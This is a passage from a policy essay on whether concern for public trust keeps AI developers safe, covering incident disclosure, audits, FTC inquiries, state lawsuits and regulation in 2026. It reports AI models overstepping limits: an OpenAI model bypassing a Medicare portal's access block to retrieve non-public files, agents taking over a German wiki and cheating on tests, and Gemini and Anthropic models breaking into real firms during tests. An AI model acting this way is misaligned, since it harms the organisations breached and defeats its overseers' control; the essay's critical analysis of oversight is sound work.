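Premise 5 is that developers keep trust by actually being safe. The public knows a developer mainly through its announcements and the incidents that come to light, and seldom sees its safety work. A company can therefore win trust by only looking safer, which is often cheaper than being safer. Events in 2026 give the premise some support, because developers that had kept quiet about break-ins by their models faced anger or criticism once the news came out. But this punishment depends on somebody finding out, and it would come too late to prevent the disasters people fear most.

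### What outsiders can judge

Reputation is a poor guide to quality even in ordinary consumer markets. Arbel (2019), in *Reputation Failure*, points out that a review helps its readers but rarely its writer, so people write too few, and mostly after very good or very bad experiences. Some reviewers also misstate what happened, for money or to look good. Reputations therefore form slowly and are often wrong, and dishonest sellers can do well for a long time. Arbel cites a comparison that found an average correlation of only 0.18 between customers' online ratings and Consumer Reports scores for the same products.

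Those customers had at least used the products. Users can tell whether a chatbot writes good code, but not whether it would help a stranger make a biological weapon, or whether its developer monitors its agents during training. A developer's reputation for safety is therefore likely to be even less accurate than its reputation for quality.

Public attention may also affect which safety problems companies work on. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. For each kind of research, they asked whether it would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. The largest group, 39% of the papers, was about training models on human feedback, which makes chatbots less offensive and more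 helpful. Only 4% were about whether AI systems seek power. Delaney and colleagues expected that work to bring little reputational benefit, since most of the danger comes from future systems.

They found no papers on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to study them. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, used it as a message board and cheated on tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Few people had heard of the problem before then, so the public could hardly have rewarded OpenAI for working on it.

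Safety tests are more visible, but a company has a reason to design tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass, because it gains from being able to claim its models are safe and may suffer if a model fails. Delaney and colleagues consider paying outside firms to develop the tests, but call this a partial solution because developers may prefer to hire firms whose tests are easier, a problem that also occurs with financial auditors.

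This is an argument about incentives, and Delaney and colleagues didn't show that any company had rigged a test. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did poorly in the company's own tests, so at least some internal tests are hard enough to fail. But those results were private, and the worry is mainly about results that a company publishes to reassure people.

### Good deeds and political money

Companies under public attack often improve something other than what they were attacked for. The sociologist Brayden King (not the King who studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme) describes research on this in *Can Citizen Campaigns and Voluntary Standards Make Businesses Socially Responsible?* (2013). Companies commonly respond to boycotts with charitable or social projects in unrelated areas. A company criticised for using sweatshops, for example, may give more to charities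 at home and do little about the factories.

King reports that about a quarter of boycotts that get some national news coverage win a public concession. But campaigners choose prominent targets because journalists are interested in them, and those companies may not be the worst offenders. He also finds that rating schemes with looser standards spread more widely, and that businesses now design many of these schemes.

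AI developers have made some promises of this kind, such as their 2023 promise to the White House to build AI that helps with climate change and cancer. Keeping that promise could do a lot of good, but it wouldn't make a model harder to misuse. The promise also isn't evidence that the developers did less safety work as a result.

Political spending is another way to gain influence with officials without changing a model. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that the network Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. By the estimate given earlier, Anthropic earned about that much in one day in the second quarter of 2026. Leading the Future wants a single federal framework instead of differing state rules. Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate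 ads* (2025) reports that Meta set up its own political committee, partly to counter state regulation.

On the other side, Public First Action, which backs candidates who want more government oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) notes that OpenAI wants only federal regulation, while Anthropic supports the stricter laws of states such as New York and California. Both companies say the political groups are independent of them, though OpenAI's policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future.

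The most direct fight over a safety law was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law. A committee in the Leading the Future network spent $8.3 million opposing him, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which relays a CNBC report. He lost 39% to 35%.

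The two sides spent similar amounts overall. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First backed won, including candidates who wrote state AI laws in Colorado and California. At least 41 of the 48 candidates whom Leading the Future backed won, but many of its candidates were in safe seats.

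A company that opposes state laws may sincerely prefer one national rule, so its opposition doesn't prove that it wants to be less careful. Anthropic's spending could also serve its own interests, by improving its image or burdening smaller rivals. The advertisements gave voters little help in judging these motives, and viewers who learned nothing about the sponsors' views on AI couldn't hold those views against them. The Los Angeles Times found the text so generic that an AI might have written it, and one advertisement praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies.

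### The disclosure problem

A company that reports an incident loses trust at once, while one that conceals it may lose nothing. Let *R* be what a company loses by reporting, *C* what it loses if outsiders expose the incident later, and *x* the chance that they do. If the company cares only about trust, it should report when

*x* × *C* > *R*

If being exposed is twice as damaging as confessing, the company will report an incident only when it thinks exposure is more than 50% likely. It may also prefer not to look for incidents, because searching its records thoroughly will give it more to confess.

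The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing information quickly loses its value if companies fear it will lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information with one another about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum says this has led to concrete improvements in safety. If so, private sharing can make developers safer without helping the public decide which of them to trust.

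### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

An OpenAI model's break-in at an Australian government website shows the harm late disclosure can do. On 18 June 2026, an internal model without the usual safeguards was researching spending on medicines. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, blocked its access to some information, the model bypassed the block and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

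OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. But OpenAI didn't notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until 10 September, 84 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after finding out. It wrote to a mailbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day.

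The government was responsible for some of the later delay. Services Australia opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six examples that didn't include the Medicare incident. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that the incident was left out because the framework has a slower track for incidents that affect other organisations.

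ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". A company has good reason to check before it alarms a foreign government, but the notice was still inaccurate after a month of checking. In the email, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) summarises a later statement in which OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

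The delay seems to have damaged trust more than the break-in did. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to notify the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. His government set up a taskforce to investigate the incident, including whether anyone had committed a crime. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He supported mandatory reporting and said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

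OpenAI's behaviour appears to have changed. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This is how premise 5 is supposed to work, with a loss of trust making a company behave better. But Services Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only because OpenAI told it. If OpenAI had said nothing, it might have avoided the taskforce and the apology, and another company could decide that staying silent is safer.

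### Prompt and late disclosure compared

In July Anthropic reported an incident that it could probably have hidden. It reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. According to ANI, Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found the cases on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. It told the public on 30 July. The Bloomberg journalists O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed the break-ins before the review.

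Anthropic may have had several reasons for being open. OpenAI had just made a similar admission, so Anthropic's was less likely to stand out. Irregular, the security firm that had built the test environments, also had to know, so keeping the secret would have depended on another company. Anthropic could also describe the events in its own way, pointing out that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that it was on the internet.

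Google had a very similar failure in May, when a Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test run by Irregular. Irregular told Google about the break-ins at the end of July. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them. Google argued that the break-ins had done no harm and that the model had stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that a Google spokesperson said the company had notified the authorities.

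Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few developers that hadn't disclosed a security lapse. For about seven weeks, it looked more careful than Anthropic, which had disclosed a similar lapse within a week. This counts heavily against premise 5, because the difference in their records during those weeks came from what they had disclosed, not how safe they were.

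| Incident in 2026 | Developer knew | Told those affected | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | 20 July | Immediately, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI announced its role on 21 July |
| Anthropic models at three organisations, from April | 24 July | 27 July, though it could reach only two | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki, from May | Weeks before September | Unclear | Reuters reported it in early September |
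| Gemini at three companies, May | End of July | Unclear, though Google says it notified the authorities | Google confirmed it on 18 September after press questions |
| OpenAI model at the Medicare portal, June | By 12 August | 10 September | Australia's government announced it in late September |

Two of the late disclosures were OpenAI's, although it had been quick to admit its part in the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its part secret. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI said it had thought the wiki incident was similar to misbehaviour it had already described. That may be true, but the five cases are roughly what one would expect if companies report sooner when they think exposure is likely, with Anthropic's as the main exception.

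### Disasters larger than the company

Even if every incident came to light, a company's fear of losing trust would be too weak to prevent the worst ones, because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose that a developer is worth $1 trillion, roughly what observers expected of Anthropic in late October. Each year it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost society $50 trillion and destroy the company. Society's expected loss is

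1/1,000 × $50 trillion = $50 billion a year

The company's is

1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

So the company's interest in trust and survival justifies spending up to $1 billion a year to remove the risk, 2% of what removing it would be worth to society. If people would trace the disaster to the company only half the time, that amount falls to $0.5 billion. A precaution that halved the risk at a cost of $5 billion a year would save society an expected $25 billion a year but save the company at most $0.5 billion, so a company that considered only its own losses would reject it.

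The developers' shared interest closes only part of this gap. If five companies worth $1 trillion each would all collapse after one company's disaster, removing the risk would be worth $5 billion a year to them jointly. That is only a tenth of society's loss, and to act on that shared interest they would first have to solve the free-rider problem. They would also reject the precaution that halves the risk, because it would cost $5 billion and save them $2.5 billion.

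Because disasters are rare, the public also has little evidence of how safe a company is. A company with a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of disaster has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a company ten times safer has a 99.9% chance. Both will almost certainly have clean records, so the safer one will earn hardly any extra trust.

Delay weakens the incentive further. If a disaster comes ten years after the decision that caused it, a company that discounts the future at 10% a year treats a $1 billion loss as about $390 million at the time of the decision. The executives responsible may also have left by then. Blame can also be hard to assign. If somebody built a weapon with advice from several models, some of them open-weight, investigators might never learn which model's advice had been decisive.

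These figures are invented, and many harms are different. A chatbot that insults its users or leaks their data does limited damage that people notice quickly and can easily trace, so its developer has good reason to prevent it. Small incidents can also warn people about larger risks before a disaster. Hiding a break-in is therefore more dangerous than one would judge from its damage alone, because the public loses some of its best evidence about how well a company controls its models.

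### Exposure and the founders' own fears

One reply is that companies can't keep up a pretence for long. A newspaper exposed Google's silence. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two researchers found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents on the German wiki just by searching the open web. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses inside OpenAI. Some employees are willing to speak out too. In July more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to deliberately pace AI development.

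Hiding something clearly does a developer more harm if it is exposed. But the wiki and Gemini incidents stayed out of the news for months, even though both had left traces on other people's computers. A decision to cut a test short leaves no such traces, so outsiders would probably learn of it only from a whistleblower. Evaluators who work for developers may not tell the public what they find. Irregular reported the Gemini break-ins to Google, and the public heard about them only after the newspaper asked questions.

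Another reply is that founders themselves fear disaster. A chief executive who thinks that AI could kill her family will value preventing it at more than 2% of the cost to society. Amodei's call to pace the industry may reflect this fear. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They still left the companies' values out of their analysis, partly because it was unclear how those values would affect the choice of research and partly because companies may care more about profit as the stakes grow.

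Fear of disaster probably makes some developers safer than concern for trust alone would. But a founder who thinks her rivals are reckless may conclude that she has to stay ahead of them, which is close to Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge to pause. Fear is also a different motive from the wish to be trusted, so if fear keeps a company safe, premise 5 doesn't explain its safety. A new chief executive who was less afraid could then make the company less safe without losing much trust.

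### Claims that outsiders can check

The most promising reply is that safe companies can prove they are safe. The 2020 report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues mostly lists ways to make developers' claims verifiable. Companies could pay outsiders who find safety flaws, keep audit trails of how they built and tested a system, share records of incidents, and measure their use of computing power precisely enough for others to check their claims about it.

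A check distinguishes safe companies from careless ones only if careless ones find it much harder to pass. Suppose passing an outside test earns a company trust worth 5. A safe company can pass at a cost of 2, but a careless one would have to spend 8 on repairs first. Only the safe company will take the test, so the public learns something from the result. If the test is so easy that the careless company can pass at a cost of 3, both will take it and the public will learn nothing from the result. So it matters a lot whether developers can choose easy tests.

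Many claims developers made in 2026 were precise but hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found only three break-ins. Google said its model had stopped each time it realised the systems were real. An outsider would need the test records to confirm either claim. Even with full access, evaluators would find it easier to confirm that a company takes certain precautions than to tell whether its yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

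Reporting deadlines are easier to verify. In its framework, OpenAI says it intends to publish a first notice "as soon as possible" when an incident affects somebody else, which leaves plenty of room for argument. A promise to notify those affected within 48 hours of discovery would be much clearer, but outsiders would still have to know when the company discovered the incident. In the Medicare case, a detailed timeline became public in late November, after an Australian senator asked the government for its emails.

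## What law, audits and the threat of regulation add

An Australian senator could ask for OpenAI's emails because OpenAI had sent them to a public agency. But most evidence about a developer's safety stays on the developer's computers, and it usually takes a law to make the company hand it over. Governments can also require audits, punish companies that break their promises and threaten new rules. Each of these could strengthen a weak premise in the argument from trust. In late 2026, though, the measures that could hurt an American developer most had little to do with its safety promises, and the penalties for breaking those promises were small or untested.

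### How outside pressure changes a company's choices

Disclosure rules help outsiders tell careful companies from careless ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would publish information about their systems to standards that policymakers set, and outsiders would check their safety claims. The law would protect employees who report problems and outside researchers who test models. Officials would also collect reports of harm after a model's release, because even a perfectly designed safety policy can't prevent every accident.

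Such rules also make it riskier to hide an incident. If *x* is the chance of exposure, *C* the loss it brings and *R* the loss from reporting, adding a fine *F* for concealment means that a company should report when

*x* × (*C* + *F*) > *R*

A fine equal to *C* makes reporting worthwhile at half the chance of exposure otherwise needed. Whistleblower protection raises *x*, the other part of the formula.

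Penalties can also end free-riding, but they have to be much larger when companies are racing. In the earlier example of five firms, each saved 4 by skipping a safety measure. If an inspector catches 60% of offenders, a fine of about 7 is enough to make the measure worthwhile. If skipping it also wins a lead worth 100, the fine has to be about 173. A regulator who can keep an unsafe model off the market doesn't need such a large fine, because a company gains no lead from a model it can't release.

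The threat of a new law gives each company a weaker incentive to spend on safety than it seems to, because all companies share the benefit of avoiding the law. Suppose a law would cost each of five companies $50 million, and each company can make the law 10 percentage points less likely by spending $10 million on safety. One company's spending then saves each of the five an expected $5 million, or $25 million in total. All five would gain if they all spent, but each would lose money by spending alone, whatever the others did. A threat against one named company, such as blocking its next model, doesn't have this problem, because the company that spends on safety gets the benefit itself.

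In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when self-regulation changes what companies do. They followed American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, including plants that had committed to police their own compliance. Those that had made this commitment were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

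Short and Toffel's results complicate the case for threats. Plants that were inspected often were more likely to keep their promises, while plants that were threatened when they made promises seem to have made more of them only for show. AI developers made their 2026 commitments under political pressure and without regular inspectors, which is close to the worst combination in those results. The comparison is loose, because the plants already had to meet detailed legal limits and AI developers mostly don't.

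### How to pay an auditor

Auditors can check promises that customers can't, but they need an incentive to check thoroughly. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a system in which governments require AI companies to hire licensed private regulators. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good tests. In the main example, a regulator that invests pays a cost of 1 and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while one that doesn't invest catches none. Companies know whether their regulator has invested before they decide how careful to be.

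The researchers compared ways for a government to pay these regulators. The figures below use their payment of 1.2 and apply to companies that are careful only when a good regulator is watching.

| Payment | Careful regulator's profit | Lax regulator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Fee that the regulator forfeits if it misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

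A flat fee fails because a lax regulator gets the same money for less work. The bounty fails because good tests deter companies from cutting corners, so a careful regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. Regulators then learn to stop investing in good tests, and companies go back to cutting corners. Only the forfeitable fee, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, makes careful work more profitable than lax work, and it has to be larger than the extra cost of that careful work.

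Even then, some regulators in the simulation became lax. If companies get into the habit of being safe no matter who regulates them, a lax regulator can collect the fee without effort until the habit wears off. The scheme also works only if the government can find out what a regulator missed. Bova and colleagues compare complacent regulators to the credit rating agencies before the 2007–8 financial crisis, when new risks went relatively unnoticed.

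Under the Joint Commitment, the company picks its auditor, and the auditor has no government fee to forfeit. The company will presumably also pay the auditor, which could be worse than any of the three schemes. If an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects four more years of work, a harsh report that brings a 40% chance of losing the client costs the auditor $8 million on average. If someone would discover an omission only 20% of the time, the penalty for it has to exceed $40 million to make honest reporting more profitable. An auditor with many clients has a reputation to lose, which could supply some of that penalty, but the Joint Commitment adds no penalty itself.

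It is also unclear what such an auditor would measure. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Joint Commitment provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass after very different audits. Findings go to a committee of the company's board, so the public may not even learn whether the company passed.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than this in separate pledges to admit evaluators. According to Nguyen at the Council on Foreign Relations, the evaluators will have the same access as employees and can publish their findings without the company's editorial control, apart from limited redactions. Publication would let customers and officials act on the results. It would also expose an evaluator who missed a problem, if that problem later came to light.

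Nguyen still doubts that people will see these evaluators as independent. AI companies have often paid them for testing and hired away their staff with better pay. He wants the companies to disclose the terms and to fund a separate non-profit body that would pay the evaluators. A developer could then cut its contribution, but it couldn't easily dismiss an evaluator over an unwelcome report.

### Whether a broken promise is deception

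The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. It has long considered a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does* describes how the agency compares what a business tells its users with what its software, rules and staff do. The agency could likewise compare an AI developer's safety policy with its testing records.

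The wording of the Joint Commitment would make such a case harder. The companies wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, argues that any government lawyer would strike out those words because nobody can prove them false. CFIUS's own agreements have to be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

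The companies' other statements are firmer. The Western Journal quotes a closing passage in which they say they "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. The timetable they agreed in December is firmer still. The FTC could easily pursue a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but it would find it much harder to pursue one that missed the date and admitted it, because breaking a promise doesn't prove that the company lied when it made it.

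Companies that promise nothing are safe from this kind of lawsuit. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord. Enforcement could also make promises vaguer, because lawyers will advise their clients to avoid specific commitments if the FTC punishes only companies that break them. Anthropic's less precise policy on pausing is already an example of a vague commitment.

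A successful case could still achieve a lot. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this sort, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. In September 2026 it proposed an order against the marketing company Amway that combined a $225 million judgment with regular audits of sales records, according to Mondaq's *FTC Updates (September 14–25, 2026)* (2026). A similar order against an AI developer would replace voluntary audits with mandatory ones. But Amway's sellers had lost money because of misleading earnings claims, and it would be harder to show what a chatbot's users had lost because its developer skipped a safety test.

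### The FTC's inquiry and the states' lawsuits

Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reports that the FTC's interest in the AI companies became public on 30 September, one day after the Joint Commitment. AI Central's critical blog post *Incumbent Advantage* puts the start of the inquiry several weeks earlier. So the agency wasn't reacting to a breach of the new promises.

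In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. In subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, the agency requested records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency is considering deception as well as carelessness. It also plans to question senior executives under oath and later send demands to other AI companies. The subpoenas are the last publicly known step. They are a way of gathering evidence and do not mean that the FTC has found a violation.

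AI Central reports that the FTC also wants testimony from METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. That would give the FTC a witness who doesn't work for the companies. But developers might become more reluctant to give evaluators access if whatever an evaluator sees could end up in a federal complaint.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they assign to security tests cause harm by hacking, but he has also called the companies' safety campaign a way of shutting out competitors. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that he sits on the White House's AI task force, which seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulating it. A company could reasonably wonder whether keeping its safety promises would protect it more than staying on good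 terms with the White House.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on 14 October, over young people's safety and mental health. Oregon filed its own suit for $2 billion on 17 November, accusing the company of lying to parents about ChatGPT's safety (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*). These cases concern chatbots' effects on children, which families can observe for themselves.

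California's lawsuit goes further because it concerns what OpenAI did inside its own lab. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, which relays a MediaPost report, says the state's attorney general accuses the company of unfair business practices. He blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety and argues that the public harm from such tests may outweigh their benefits. He is asking for money and a court order against the practices. Unlike a deception case, this one doesn't require a broken promise, so the same kind of claim could be brought against companies that never made one. A few days earlier, the advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to try to halt further AI development. None of these claims had been tried by early December.

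### What the different sides want

The Trump administration argues for self-policing on the grounds that companies understand their own models and know they have to control them. "I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," the president told reporters (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*). He stressed how complex the models are and argued that voluntary rules balance safety with progress. His officials add that slowing down would help China. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the terms offered to the companies are to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

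Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called fears about AI a distraction but said that developers should be held responsible for damage their agents cause. This position is more coherent than its critics allow if the government can still punish companies. Companies would then choose their own precautions and pay when those failed. That works for harms a company can afford to pay for, but not for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

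The Cato Institute likes the flexibility and thinks audits could help courts tell negligence from honest accidents. But its approval is conditional. It wants to know which agency decides whether controls are "robust", whether a company that passes its audit is safe from prosecution, and what penalties the government can impose. It also objects that small companies had no say in rules that may one day govern them.

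Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wants enforceable rules for AI companies. In his 2026 article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he argues that these companies should make decisions with the public interest in mind. He and Blair Levin had made the economic argument two years earlier in Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*. They expected that without uniform, enforceable standards, some companies would cut corners for profit and leave everyone else to deal with the consequences. This is the free-rider problem again, but here it harms the public as well as other developers.

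Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, argue that only swift legislation can restore Americans' trust in AI. If they are right, AI developers' shared interest in trust gives them a reason to ask for regulation and end self-governance.

Nguyen's proposed self-regulatory organisation is a compromise between these views. It is modelled on FINRA, which is funded by American brokers and writes and enforces rules for them under federal supervision. An article in Lawfare recommends the same model and notes that financial regulators have had nearly a century to refine it. The industry would supply the expertise and most of the money, and the government would supply the authority to punish. Such a body could therefore do what AI developers can't do for themselves under antitrust law.

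The developers' requests differ mainly in who would have final authority. Axios reported in July that Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block models from the day the agency opened. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, preferred a body like FINRA, with voluntary reviews that could later become a condition of selling a model. The international forum Altman proposed would use access to markets and frontier models to make countries and companies comply. Only Amodei's proposal would immediately give a government the power to stop a competitor that refused to cooperate.

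On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI repeated their calls for stricter AI safety rules, pointing to their own recent decisions to pause testing and hold back models (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Their argument makes sense if they worry about rivals who won't pause, though an opponent of regulation could use the same pauses as evidence that companies don't need it.

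### Capture, obsolescence and arbitrary power

Regulation can protect large companies from competition. AI Central argues that the six signatories of the Joint Commitment already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so a law based on the same four steps would cost them little. Smaller firms and open-weight developers would have to set up all of these. The signatories would also have written the rules and shown that they comply before the rules took effect.

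A revenue threshold can reduce this problem. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. That spares start-ups, though it wouldn't spare a successful open-weight company. Capture could also work the other way, with large companies persuading legislators to keep the rules weak. Neither possibility is a reason to oppose a law that makes the largest developers disclose more.

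Detailed technical rules may be out of date before they take effect. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* gives this as a reason to rely on independent audits, which other regulated industries already use. Bommasani and colleagues have a related worry about thresholds, and they recommend letting officials change what a threshold measures as well as where it is set. A duty to report a break-in within a fixed time should go out of date more slowly than a list of required tests.

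Koonin argues in a Hoover Institution paper that regulating AI development, as distinct from its use, can be futile or even counterproductive. The knowledge is published, computing power is for sale, and no single country can limit what others build. This is a serious objection to banning certain capabilities, but a weaker one to requiring disclosure and audits. Those don't depend on stopping every developer in the world, and only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models.

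Fear of arbitrary power is harder to answer, because officials have already used their power unpredictably. But the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without any AI safety statute. A law that specified the regulator, the standard and the right of appeal would protect companies from arbitrary treatment better than a voluntary agreement with the president. A law that left everything to an official's judgment would make the problem worse.

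### How credible the threat is now

American developers face several possible punishments, and most of them are a poor match for their safety promises.

| Source of pressure | What it can do | Link to a developer's safety promises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, and limits on sales in the EU | Moderate, through legal duties to assess and reduce serious risks | Powers only months old |
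| California's 2025 act | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Direct, because a company must follow the framework it publishes | Small fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | Direct, through published safety policies | Not yet in force |
| FTC | Court orders, audits and sometimes large payments | Direct in a deception case | No complaint so far, and a chairman close to the White House |
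| State lawsuits | Damages and injunctions | Partial | Slow and untested |
| New Congress | Subpoenas, and perhaps a law | Could be direct | The president's veto |
| Federal export controls | Switching off a model almost at once | Weak | Officials' reasons are hard to predict |

The European Union has the broadest regulatory powers over the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. The maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $138 million based on its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, or about $1 billion based on its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the company earned $138 million roughly every 18 hours. Losing the European market would cost far more, but developers have had only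 a few months to judge whether the Commission would take that step.

California's act comes closest to making a company's promises legally binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the act wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

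The fine is also tiny, since one million dollars is about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Much of the definition of a critical incident depends on death or injury, so a break-in like the one at the Medicare portal might not count. The act does more by forcing companies to put claims on record, because a false claim could later support a much larger case.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills that would also require annual third-party audits. An audit requirement in even one large state could set a standard for all the main developers, since they would be unlikely to train a separate model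 for each state.

Congress is a weaker threat to developers than November's election results suggest. Democrats will control it from January, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In the earlier model of pre-emption, companies had no reason to offer anything when a campaign for a law had a 20% chance of success or less. The chance of a strict federal law before 2029 may well be that low, unless another serious incident changes Republican minds. A mild law that overrides state laws seems more likely, and it could leave developers facing a weaker threat of regulation than they do now.

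Developers have seen that political pressure can fade quickly. After the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 companies whether they would keep the safety commitments they had made to President Biden. Only some said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A company deciding whether to delay a model has to guess who will be in office when it faces the consequences.

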